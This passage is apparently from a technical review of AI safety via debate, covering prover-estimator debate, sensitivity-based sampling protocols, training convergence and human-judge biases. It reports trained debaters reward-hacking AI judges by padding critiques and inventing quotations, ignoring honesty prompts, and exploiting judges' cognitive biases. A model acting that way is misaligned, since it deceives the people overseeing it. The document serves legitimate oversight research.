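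- Soundness: for every strategy in 𝒜, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps Alice's average reward over all questions to at most ℙ[Alice's answer is correct]/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*. Bob's strategy is a circuit whose size is at most a constant times *q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/*η*², and which may consult Alice's strategy at every gate.

These are bounds on rewards. The 1/256 in the example is not a chance of winning, because there is no winner in the sense of the earlier protocols.

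Soundness does not require stability, because Bob has a strategy that limits Alice's reward even if she chooses an unstable split or one with sub-claims that nobody can answer. If a designer is wrong about stability, honesty may earn too little, but lying still cannot earn more than the theorem allows.

We can also use Alice's reward to check whether training has worked, but only if Bob is well trained. If her reward averages 0.99/256 against a Bob who plays his best reply, and *η* is 0.01/256, then her answers must be correct on at least 98% of questions.

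#### Arguments that the protocol rules out

The protocol doesn't distinguish an honest argument from an obfuscated one with the same structure. Suppose Alice's 600-digit number really is prime, and she defends this by halving the range of possible factors 1,000 times. Each split has *ρ* = 2, because both halves must be free of factors. The honest reward is then 1/2¹⁰⁰¹, which is practically zero.

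A dishonest Bob can exploit this by giving the main claim 0% and each half of the range 50%, exactly as an honest Bob would for a composite number. His error halves every round and is only about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ when a human exposes it. Honest Alice needs a shorter or more stable argument. She has one for primality, but there may be none for other questions.

### What the small reward costs Bob

With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, an Alice who is always honest earns 1/256 on each question if all the conditions hold. If she is wrong on a fraction *γ* of questions, soundness limits her to (1 − *γ*)/256 + *η*. Honesty is therefore certain to earn her more only if *η* is smaller than *γ*/256. Because the size of Bob's circuit grows with 1/*η*², the factor of 256 is squared in the circuit's size.

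| Wrong answers that must not pay | Largest *η* | 1/*η*² | 1/*η*² if the honest reward were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of questions | 0.00039 | 6.6 million | 100 |
| 5% of questions | 0.00020 | 26 million | 400 |
| 1% of questions | 0.00004 | 655 million | 10,000 |

Every extra split multiplies 1/*η*² by another 16.

The number of sub-claims matters even more. Suppose each claim follows from a majority of seven sub-claims, of which four are true. If any of the four were false, the conclusion would change, so *ρ* is 4. The factor 2^(3*q*) is then about 2 million. For the 5% row of the table, the full bound is about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ times *n*, excluding the unknown constant. Yet three splits into seven produce only 343 final sub-claims, and a debater who can predict human answers could check them all.

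Li and colleagues point out that if the debaters explore the whole tree of sub-claims, doubly-efficient debate settles the question with a single human answer. This takes about *q*^*d* steps. The bound for prover-estimator debate grows with *ρ*^(2*d*), so it can be smaller than *q*^*d* only if *q* is greater than *ρ*². With *ρ* = 4 this means at least 17 sub-claims per split, and 2^(3*q*) is then more than 2 × 10¹⁵. The tree has to be very deep before the saving makes up for that. A much smaller circuit than the one in the proof may be enough for Bob, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

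### The 2026 correction

The 2025 preprint stated a stronger main theorem, which was wrong. It guaranteed an honest Alice a reward of about 1/*n*, even when the length of the full argument was a larger power of *n*, *n*^*c*. The preprint defined stability using a sub-claim's conditional probability, which is its chance of being true given particular answers to the earlier sub-claims. The revision uses the marginal probability, which is the sub-claim's overall chance of being true.

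In the preprint's protocol, Bob gave his probabilities one at a time, each after seeing the random draws for the earlier sub-claims. Alice could pick a sub-claim and challenge the conditional probability he had given it. The example with ten sub-claims, one of them false, shows why this is a problem.

Suppose the random draw marks the third sub-claim as false. Bob knows that only one is false, so his conditional probability for the fourth is 100%. But the draw is unrelated to where the error really is, so the fourth sub-claim is still false one time in ten. Alice can pick it, object that Bob's probability is too high, and gain 0.1 on average without knowing anything about the error.

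Bob could avoid this by giving each sub-claim 90% regardless of the earlier draws. But then the chance that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which contradicts the 0% he gave the main claim, and Alice could earn a reward for that instead. With marginal probabilities he avoids both problems, because he can say that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true.

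#### Independent evidence no longer guarantees stability

The change also makes stability harder to achieve. The preprint called a split stable if changing every conditional probability by less than *ε* changed the conclusion's probability by less than *ρε*, with *ρ* below 1. It proved that such splits exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgement. The proof replaced each judgement with a majority vote over the evidence.

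Suppose a claim follows from ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and a majority of 99 pieces of evidence decides each one. All the evidence is correct. If each piece had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority would almost never be wrong, so this split easily meets the old definition.

Under the new definition, Bob may make the errors coincide. He says that exactly one of the ten votes has gone wrong, with 50 of its 99 pieces of evidence false, and that each vote is equally likely to be the wrong one. The conclusion is then certainly false, although each piece of evidence has about a 95% chance of being true. An error of five percentage points in each piece becomes an error of 100 points in the conclusion, so *ρ* is about 20, compared with 10 without the extra evidence.

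The proof that independent evidence produces stable splits therefore doesn't apply to the revised definition. Readers comparing the two versions also need to know which *ρ* a result refers to, because they can't infer the revised *ρ* from a value of 1/2 in the preprint. The revised *ρ* is at least 1 whenever the sub-claims can change the conclusion.

### How the guarantee is weaker

Unlike Definition 4.1, Theorem 6.1 lets Bob's strategy depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues describe this as technically much weaker and note that the dependence may be complicated. The circuit in the proof uses Alice's strategy at its gates, so a designer can't write Bob's instructions without first knowing Alice's strategy.

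The designer therefore has to train Alice as a Stackelberg leader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he is always close to his best reply. If Bob stops learning while Alice continues, she may find a pattern in his probabilities that no earlier version of her could exploit.

The revised Theorem 6.2 describes what happens if training comes close to such an equilibrium. Suppose the splits are stable on a fraction 1 − *ε* of questions, Alice can answer all the sub-claims on the same fraction, and no change of strategy she could commit to would raise her reward by *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) or more. Then her answers are wrong on less than a fraction 5*ε* of questions. In the running example with *ε* = 1%, the last condition requires training to come within 0.00004 of the best reward, in a debate where the final answer alone can be worth up to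 1. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models in the two roles, and Bob's probabilities did not reliably improve.

Soundness also holds only on average over the questions. Suppose that 90% of the claims in *μ* are true and neither debater can tell which. Alice always answers "true", and Bob always says 90%. Her average opening reward is 0.9/256, her share of correct answers divided by 256, as the theorem requires. But she earns the same average reward on false claims as on true ones, so her reward on a particular claim is no evidence of whether that claim is true.

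## Limiting how much an argument rests on single sub-claims

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find a false sub-claim, but his strategy depends on Alice's, and the protocol's guarantee holds only on average. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems that has neither drawback. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob can either win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to a few errors, or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round. Random picks work because Alice may use only arguments in which a false conclusion requires many false sub-claims.

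### Ninety-nine papers

In Li and colleagues' example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. All parties agree to accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers, and Alice says 66 of them are correct and support the claim.

A majority of 99 papers is at least 50. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice has misreported at least 17 of the 66 she says support it. If Bob checks one of those 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of picking one she misreported. He ignores the other 33, because any error there would mean the claim has more support than she said.

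If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false report is enough to overturn it, and Bob's chance may be as low as 1/50. In this example, *ρ* is one divided by Bob's worst-case chance.

| Papers that support the claim, according to Alice | False reports needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Bob's worst-case chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 4% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
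| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

If the designer sets a limit of *ρ* = 4, Alice must claim at least 66 supporting papers.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Let *f* be any rule that combines sub-claims into a conclusion, and let *z* be the list of Alice's answers. A set *E* of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing only her answers on *E* changes the conclusion. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block.

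The fractional block sensitivity of *f* at *z* is the solution of a linear program, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints:

fbs_*z*(*f*) = max Σ_*E* *w*_*E*,

where each sensitive block *E* has a weight *w*_*E* ≥ 0, and the weights of the blocks that contain any one sub-claim add up to at most 1. In other words, we pack as much weight as possible into the sensitive blocks without overloading any sub-claim.

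Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights on the sub-claims instead:

fbs_*z*(*f*) = min Σ_*i* *t*_*i*,

where each sub-claim *i* has a weight *t*_*i* ≥ 0, and the weights inside every sensitive block add up to at least 1. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls the two quantities a packing number and a hitting number.

The packing can never weigh more than the hitting weights, because

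Σ_*E* *w*_*E* ≤ Σ_*E* *w*_*E* (Σ_(*i* in *E*) *t*_*i*) = Σ_*i* *t*_*i* (Σ_(*E* containing *i*) *w*_*E*) ≤ Σ_*i* *t*_*i*.

The best packing and the best hitting weights have the same total, by the duality theorem of linear programming. We can check this for the 66 papers. Giving each paper a weight of 1/17 puts at least 1 on every sensitive block, and these weights add up to 66/17. Spreading a total weight of 66/17 evenly over all groups of 17 papers puts exactly 1 on each paper. Since the two totals are equal, neither solution can be improved, and the fractional block sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

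Bob's sampling probabilities are the *t*-weights divided by their total. If Alice places her errors at random, using the *w*-weights divided by their total as probabilities, no single sub-claim is false with probability greater than 1/*ρ*. This *ρ* is also the *ρ* of prover-estimator debate, since *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that a split is *ρ*-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most *ρ*.

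#### Arguments in which every step matters

Suppose Alice's claim is true only if all *q* of its sub-claims are true, and she says they all are. Each sub-claim is then a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of at least 1, so *ρ* = *q*. A single error could be in any sub-claim, and the structure of the argument doesn't help Bob find it. Obfuscation therefore works on such arguments, which can contain what *Debate update* calls a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

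In the halving debate, each claim depends on two halves, so *ρ* is 2. After *d* rounds, *ρ*^*d* equals the number of steps in the computation, so sampling is no better than checking steps at random. The contract with a million passages has the same problem.

The same rule is easy to check if Alice says the conclusion is false. She must call at least one sub-claim false, and she is wrong about the conclusion only if every sub-claim she called false is true. Bob can pick any sub-claim she called false, so *ρ* is 1. The sensitivity therefore depends on Alice's answers as well as the rule.

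#### Uneven weights

Now suppose the claim requires the agent's data to be genuine as well as a majority of the 99 papers. One lie about the data is enough to overturn the conclusion. The best weights are 1 for the data and 1/17 for each of the 66 papers, which add up to about 4.9. Bob checks the data 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2% of the time. Whether Alice lies about the data or about 17 papers, he has a 20% chance of picking a false sub-claim.

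A judge who picked evenly from the 67 sub-claims would check the data only 1.5% of the time. The robustness that Chen and colleagues require for a single prover counts all oracle answers equally, which is its main difference from a limit on fractional block sensitivity. A computation that tolerates a fraction *ε* of wrong answers has a fractional block sensitivity of at most 1/*ε*, but the sensitivity can also be low when one wrong answer out of 100 changes the result, as in the example.

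### The protocol

The parties first agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, a depth *d* and a limit *ρ*. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false. Each of the *d* rounds then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims and says whether each is true. If the rule applied to her answers doesn't give her answer for the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual linear program. If the total weight is greater than *ρ*, Alice loses.
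3. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*_*i*/Σ*t*_*j*. It becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

After *d* rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

The rule may also reject a split. Correct answers to the sub-claims must always give the correct answer to the claim, and Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this. Alice therefore can't support her claim with 99 unrelated papers.

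Step 2 needs a safeguard because a dishonest Bob could say that every split is too sensitive. The judge can require him to present *w*-weights that add up to more than *ρ*. The judge then checks, without needing human answers, that each block changes the conclusion and that no sub-claim carries a weight above 1. If Alice says 50 papers support the claim, Bob presents each paper as a block with weight 1.

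The linear program can be large, since *q* sub-claims may have up to 2^*q* sensitive blocks. It is manageable when *q* is small or the rule is simple, such as a majority vote, where Bob only has to count.

### Why Bob catches a false claim with probability at least *ρ*^(−*d*)

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and her split passes both checks. Let *E* be the set of sub-claims she answered incorrectly. Her answers lead to her wrong conclusion. Reversing the answers in *E* makes all the answers correct, so the rule then gives the correct conclusion. *E* is therefore a sensitive block.

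The weights in *E* add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most *ρ*. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim in *E* with probability

Σ_(*i* in *E*) *t*_*i* / Σ_*j* *t*_*j* ≥ 1/*ρ*.

If he does, Alice starts the next round with another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, her answer is still wrong with probability at least (1/*ρ*)^*d*, and the human then contradicts her. If she fails a check before then, she loses sooner. The bound covers every Alice, including one with unlimited computing power who adapts to Bob's earlier picks, because Bob's chance of success in each round is at least 1/*ρ* whatever happened before.

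This is the surviving-falsehood proof with a random choice in place of a correct one. Bob never has to know which sub-claims are false.

### One loss decides

With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, Bob is guaranteed only a 1/64 chance of catching a lie, so a liar may survive 63 runs out of 64. A single run therefore doesn't meet the soundness requirement that Brown-Cohen and colleagues set for doubly-efficient debate, which is that a dishonest Alice must win less than half the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate fixes this. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. A liar's chance of surviving every run is below 1/2 after 45 runs and below 1% after 293. A majority vote over the runs would instead let the liar win almost every time.

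| Rounds | Bob's chance per run with *ρ* = 4 | Runs for 99% | Final sub-claims with *q* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 293 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1,177 | 96,059,601 |

The saving comes entirely from *ρ* being smaller than *q*. With seven sub-claims per split, three rounds produce only 343 final sub-claims, so 293 runs save little. If all 99 sub-claims in every split have to be true, *ρ* is 99, and reaching 99% takes about 4.5 million runs, several times the work of checking every final sub-claim once.

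Rejecting Alice's claim after a single loss also requires reliable human answers. If people give the wrong answer 1% of the time, independently in each run, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 runs. A designer should therefore put the question to a panel whenever Alice appears to lose, and reject her claim only if the panel confirms the loss.

### What an honest Alice needs

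An honest Alice wins every run if she can find a suitable split in each round and answer every sub-claim in it correctly. With three rounds of 99 sub-claims, she gives 297 answers per run. Sampling doesn't make those answers easier to find. Each of the first 99 sub-claims rests on 9,801 final ones. Unless she has a faster way of knowing the answers, she has to work through all 970,299 final sub-claims.

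In a discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving explains why Alice's knowledge has to be a separate requirement. Someone could rewrite a problem as a polynomial over a finite field and present its many values as evidence. But as with the lawyer's judgements about four passages, each new value may depend on all the original answers, so Alice might be unable to work out any of the new values.

There may also be no suitable split. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. The claim is true, but if Alice honestly reports 50, she loses at once because *ρ* is 50. She does better to exaggerate and report 66, because her split then passes the check and Bob picks one of her 16 false reports only 24% of the time.

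Over 17 runs, Alice's chance of surviving falls below 1%, but she would have no chance at all if she were honest. Li and colleagues write that honesty is the best policy on each question, but this is true only of questions with a sufficiently stable argument. For other questions, a designer could let Alice say that the evidence is too close to defend, and give her a better result for saying so than for losing.

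### No checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that every method of checking such an argument needs about *ρ*^*d* human answers. Their Theorem 5.1 treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims, can talk to Alice without limit, and can ask the oracle at most *m* questions.

Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least *ρ* at the correct answers. Then for every such checker there is a second oracle that reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most *mρ*^(−*d*). A checker that errs with probability at most *ε* under both oracles therefore needs

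*m* ≥ (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d*.

For *ρ* = 4, three rounds and a 1% error, this is at least 63 questions, compared with the protocol's 293. The ratio between them doesn't grow with the depth of the tree.

The proof hides a set of errors where the checker is unlikely to look:

1. For each final sub-claim, work out the probability that the checker asks about it under the original oracle. These probabilities add up to at most *m*.
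2. Consider the first split. If we draw a sensitive block at random using the *w*-weights, each sub-claim is in it with probability at most 1/*ρ*. On average, the block therefore receives at most a fraction 1/*ρ* of the checker's attention, so at least one block receives no more than that.
3. Repeat this inside each sub-claim of that block. After *d* levels, the chosen final sub-claims receive at most a fraction *ρ*^(−*d*) of the attention.
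4. Reverse the oracle's answers on those final sub-claims. This changes the answers to the sub-claims chosen at each level, and so the main claim.

Alice behaves the same way under both oracles, so the checker sees the same debate unless it asks about one of the altered sub-claims. The probability that it asks about one is at most *mρ*^(−*d*).

The sensitivities multiply from level to level, as in earlier work on nested functions. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, show that a simpler measure, ordinary block sensitivity, can be misleading here. It is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, which is three for the 66 papers. They discuss a function of six variables whose ordinary block sensitivity is 4 on every input, but whose growth per level approaches 4.5 when copies of it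 are nested many levels deep. A designer who used the simpler measure to choose the number of runs could choose too few.

#### The black-box assumption

The lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. It also assumes that the final questions are all different, because if 99 sub-claims led to the same question, one answer would settle all 99.

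For the 600-digit number from the previous section, halving the range of possible factors about 1,000 times gives a *ρ*^*d* of about 10³⁰⁰. If divisibility were a black box, no checker could succeed with far fewer questions than that. But divisibility follows known rules, which the Miller–Rabin test uses to check quickly whether the number is prime.

Human judgements lie in between. If one paper from a laboratory turns out to be fraudulent, a sensible checker looks at that laboratory's other papers next, but the theorem does not allow for such patterns. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to relax the black-box assumption. They doubt that anyone could drop it entirely, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does.

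The bound also applies to the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob predicts every human answer and the judge asks for only one.

### Is Bob's sampling a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues call honesty dominant for both debaters, but in a single run honesty isn't dominant for Bob. If Alice always lies about the same 17 papers, sampling catches her 26% of the time, but Bob catches her every time if he always picks one of those 17. Sampling is better when he can't predict her lies, because it guarantees him 1/*ρ* wherever she puts them.

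*Quantum Certificate Complexity* (Aaronson) analyses almost the same game. One player picks a position to check, and the other picks an input that changes the function's value. The first player wins if that input differs from the claimed one at the chosen position. The minimax theorem gives this game a value, which corresponds to the 17/66 in the example. If Alice chooses her 17 lies at random and Bb has no other information, every pick among the 66 papers is equally good, so he can't do better than 17/66.

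For a single run, the theorem guarantees Bob a minimum chance of winning but doesn't make sampling a dominant strategy. After 293 runs, sampling wins with probability at least 99%, so no alternative can beat it by more than one percentage point. A designer who trains Bob on single-run results can't rely on this, because if Alice's lies are predictable, the training would reward Bob for giving up sampling.

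### Does the protocol need Bob?

The linear program depends only on the agreed rule and Alice's stated answers, so a judge with a computer can solve it, toss the coins and question Alice alone. The protocol, which Li and colleagues present as a debate, therefore needs only one prover for the bound of *ρ*^(−*d*) to hold, and nobody has to assume that one of two debaters is honest. Having the judge solve the linear program also keeps the sampling probabilities fixed during training.

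Earlier results support the same conclusion. Aaronson studies a verifier who receives a claimed input and checks a few random positions, each suitably weighted. He notes that Ran Raz and colleagues had already shown that asking the prover more rounds of questions doesn't reduce the number of positions to check. Chen and colleagues also use one prover and random checks, but their protocols need a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas here Alice can choose her splits as she goes.

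Bob can still contribute in two ways that the published protocol doesn't use. One is to predict human answers. Without him, people have to answer a question at the end of each run. If Bob predicts each answer and calls in a person only when he thinks Alice is wrong, exposing a lie he notices takes only one human answer.

| Method for 970,299 final sub-claims | Answers that Bob predicts | Answers from people | Chance of exposing a lie |
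|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-transcript debate | 970,299 | 1 | 100% |
| The judge samples without Bob | None | 293 | At least 99% |
| Bob samples and reports a false answer | 293 | 1 | At least 99% |

The figures with Bob assume he is honest and predicts accurately. If he stays silent about Alice's lies, none of them are caught, so the judge should still send a random sample of the final sub-claims to people.

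Bob could also contribute knowledge of the subject. If he recognises a false sub-claim in every round, he can win every run instead of one in 64. The judge could let him choose the sub-claims in half the runs and sample them in the other half. With 586 runs, the 293 sampled runs catch a liar with probability 99%, even if all of Bob's choices are useless.

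## Checking the assumptions for trained debaters

Developers can't program an honest strategy directly into a language model, so they reward the model for winning debates and rely on training to find the strategy that the theorem describes. For training to find it, self-play has to converge, the model has to be capable of honest play, and the debaters have to predict human answers accurately. Even then, the verdicts can be wrong if the human answers they depend on are wrong.

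### Does self-play settle down?

Two debaters who learn from each other can keep cycling through the same strategies. In the earlier example of a transcript with one error, Bob could search the first half, search the second half or skim both. If each debater trains only against the other's latest version, Alice puts the error in the first half and Bob learns to search there. She then moves it to the second half, he follows, and she moves it back. Skimming is the only strategy that guarantees Bob a 60% chance of winning, but he never learns it, because searching the correct half always beats the version of Alice he is training against.

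Training against a mixture of her past versions can fix this. If between 40% and 60% of those versions put the error in the first half, searching only one half wins at most 60% of the time, whichever half it is, and skimming does at least as well.

Game theorists measure this kind of learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have won by using the best single strategy from the start against the same sequence of opponents. If both players' average regret shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game, their average play over all of training approaches a Nash equilibrium. But the final version of each debater, which developers would normally use, may still be far from equilibrium.

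*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how fast regret can shrink in a game as large as debate. If a message is 1,000 bits long, there are *N* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, too many for any algorithm to try one by one. The paper assumes that each player has a procedure for finding the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. Even with this procedure, an efficient player's regret can still grow with √*N* in some games, which here is 2⁵⁰⁰. If the player adds random noise to the rewards before looking for the best reply, regret after *T* rounds is at most about √(*T* ln *N*). The average regret per round is then at most about √(ln *N*/*T*), which falls to 0.05 after about 277,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor.

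Training a neural network may not find the best strategy. It makes small improvements to the current strategy and may stop when no small change helps, even if a very different strategy would do better. The same network also has to learn a separate game for every question. When Xinyi Chen and colleagues added noise in debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading-comprehension questions, the judge chose the correct answer more often. But they didn't train the debaters, so this result isn't evidence about whether training converges.

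Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind provide more direct evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained a single Gemini model to play both roles in front of a weaker AI judge. Alice solved a mathematics problem, and Bob criticised her solution in at most 100 words. Because the win rate can stay steady while both sides are still changing, the researchers also matched debaters from each stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of the run and Alice for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

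We would expect this near an equilibrium. But matches against slightly older or newer opponents can't reveal a winning strategy that none of them has tried.

### Can the model play the honest strategy?

A strategy that runs in polynomial time may still require more accuracy than a model has. In the whole-transcript protocol, if Bob misjudges one step in a million, he makes at least one mistake in 63% of million-step transcripts. If his mistake comes before Alice's error, he challenges a correct step and loses, so he needs to recheck each objection before raising it.

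Bob also has to know something the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, find that debate helps an AI judge only if the critic can tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than a judge who has read only the opening argument.

A debater who knows the correct answer may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to reward Bob. When he only had to say whether a solution was correct, he learned to do so accurately. When he had to convince the judge of the true verdict, he improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was noisy.

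The judge in the theorem can't dismiss a correct objection, because it follows a fixed rule and checks the step that Bob names. The AI judge in the experiment decided from its overall impression of the exchange, so a correct objection could still lose. A designer who wants the theorem's guarantee has to keep its rules for both the judge and the debaters.

A designer also can't get honest play just by prompting for it. One prompt in these experiments told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. Late in training, he rarely conceded and behaved just like a Bob prompted to attack. Training also made Alice ignore a prompt to give wrong answers, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and they haven't yet tried it on models that learned to mislead during training.

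### Do the debaters predict the judge?

In doubly-efficient debate, people answer a question only when the debaters disagree about it. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, they may make the same wrong prediction. Suppose both expect reviewers to approve the second passage of a contract, when reviewers would reject it. Bob's transcript then matches Alice's, so he has nothing to challenge, and her false claim wins. No human sees the passage, so training never corrects the mistake.

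Developers can look for shared mistakes by having people check a random sample of undisputed steps. If both debaters are wrong on 1% of these steps, a sample of 300 will include at least one such step with probability 95%. Sampling therefore measures how common shared mistakes are, but a sample this size has almost no chance of finding a single bad passage among a million.

Predicting the judge well is also different from knowing the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions before judges with assigned personalities, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. Models tended to prefer the side that suited the judge's personality over the side that matched their earlier answers. In the oracle model, choosing the side that suits the judge counts as honest play, so verdicts follow the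 judge's mistakes more closely as debaters get better at predicting the judge.

### Errors that repetition can't remove

Random errors by the judge average out over many debates, but systematic errors push verdicts in the same direction. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured one kind of systematic error by having 369 people each judge a debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon or length. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied the rewriting equally to debaters accusing the culprit and debaters accusing an innocent suspect.

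The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, and only one side used the tricks in each debate. The effect may be smaller for ordinary arguments, or when both sides use them.

When repeated debates are decided by majority vote, even a modest bias can make the result almost always wrong. Suppose an honest debater wins 55% of debates, so that a majority vote over 921 of them is right at least 99% of the time. If a bias towards the opponent lowers that win rate by 8.6 percentage points, to 46.4%, the honest debater wins the majority vote less than 2% of the time.

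People may also trust AI systems too readily. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 freelancers assess a model's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation. After researching the answers online, the participants were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The study didn't test multi-turn debates, in which an opponent could have argued against those answers.

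Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research involves many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They doubt that debate can solve this problem, because debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that are likely to be wrong together.

Training makes these errors worse, because it rewards debaters for finding them. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, which had no word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. With a deliberately weakened judge, he learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution. The researchers think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but made it harder for Bob to explain a subtle error.

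#### Letting Bob overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate protocol for handling systematic human errors. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction *ε* of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore replace the human answers to a fraction *ε* of questions with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up under any such replacement.

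In the earlier example, Alice's claim is true if at least 50 of 99 papers support it. Suppose *ε* is 10%, measured over these 99 papers, so that Bob can overrule nine answers. If human raters would say that 66 papers support the claim, Bob can reduce the count only to 57, and Alice wins. If they would say that 55 papers support it, he can reduce the count to 46, and she loses.

Alice always loses when her claim is false. At most 49 papers support such a claim, and human errors add at most nine more, all of which Bob can remove. But Alice also loses with some true claims. For example, if she claims that a contract is sound, and this requires every passage to be sound, she can never win because Bob needs to overrule only one answer.

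To stop Bob from choosing his rejections to suit the debate, Irving suggests saving a copy of him before the debate starts and asking the copy which answers it would reject. The judge can ask this copy randomly chosen questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers.

The value of *ε* depends on which questions we count. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally see, while trained debaters steer every debate towards the other 1%. Developers can measure *ε* on the questions that debates produce, but these may be so unusual that we have little reason to expect people to answer them well.

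In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how to measure *ε* for questions with no known correct answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise *ε* until debate stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. This would give them about as much protection as possible while keeping debate useful, but it wouldn't show whether that protection was enough.

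### A judge who falls for false rebuttals

Irving's protocol requires human errors to be rare. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay by Abram Demski, considers a judge whom either debater may mislead at any point, but who recognises a mistake once someone explains it. In one of his examples, an AI system proposes a route for a travelling salesman, and the judge does not check the length of a route if the system calls it "peaceful", but simply approves it.

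Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into parts they can answer. Demski tries to justify debate without this idea. He assumes that every bad argument, including a bad rebuttal, has a rebuttal that shows what is wrong with it.

A debater who has run out of honest replies may offer a false one, hoping that the debate will stop before the opponent can answer. Demski therefore proposes scoring every turn. A rebuttal that convinces the judge earns 1 point, and the debater whose argument it defeats loses 2. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, and the opponent exposes every false rebuttal if the debate continues. A false rebuttal then earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points on average, so conceding is better. If the penalty were only 1 point, a false rebuttal would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so lying would be better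 than conceding.

Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the larger penalty could also discourage the honest debater from objecting. If Alice lies, Bob gains 1 point by exposing her but loses 2 if she then convinces the judge with a false rebuttal. If she is more likely than not to succeed, Bob does better to concede and leave her lie unchallenged.

Their discussion showed that the outcome depends on whether the dishonest debater runs out of convincing rebuttals. If some honest arguments have no convincing false rebuttal, and the debate is long enough to reach one of those arguments, the honest debater gets the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium under ordinary zero-sum scoring. But if every argument, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, the winner may be whoever speaks last, and both honesty and dishonesty can be equilibria. Shah argued that no scoring rule could then make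 honesty the only equilibrium, because the judge would react the same way to true and false arguments.

Demski conceded that he had little argument left for the 2-point penalty. He fell back on the claim that false rebuttals may always exist but be harder to find than true ones, so debaters who start training honest might stay honest. Shah agreed that someone could make a case for debate on this basis, and gave up his own claim that Demski's assumptions implied a form of factored cognition.

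Demski's claim about training is close to the hypothesis of Irving, Christiano and Amodei that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The claim is less reassuring about stronger debaters, who may find false rebuttals that weaker ones miss.

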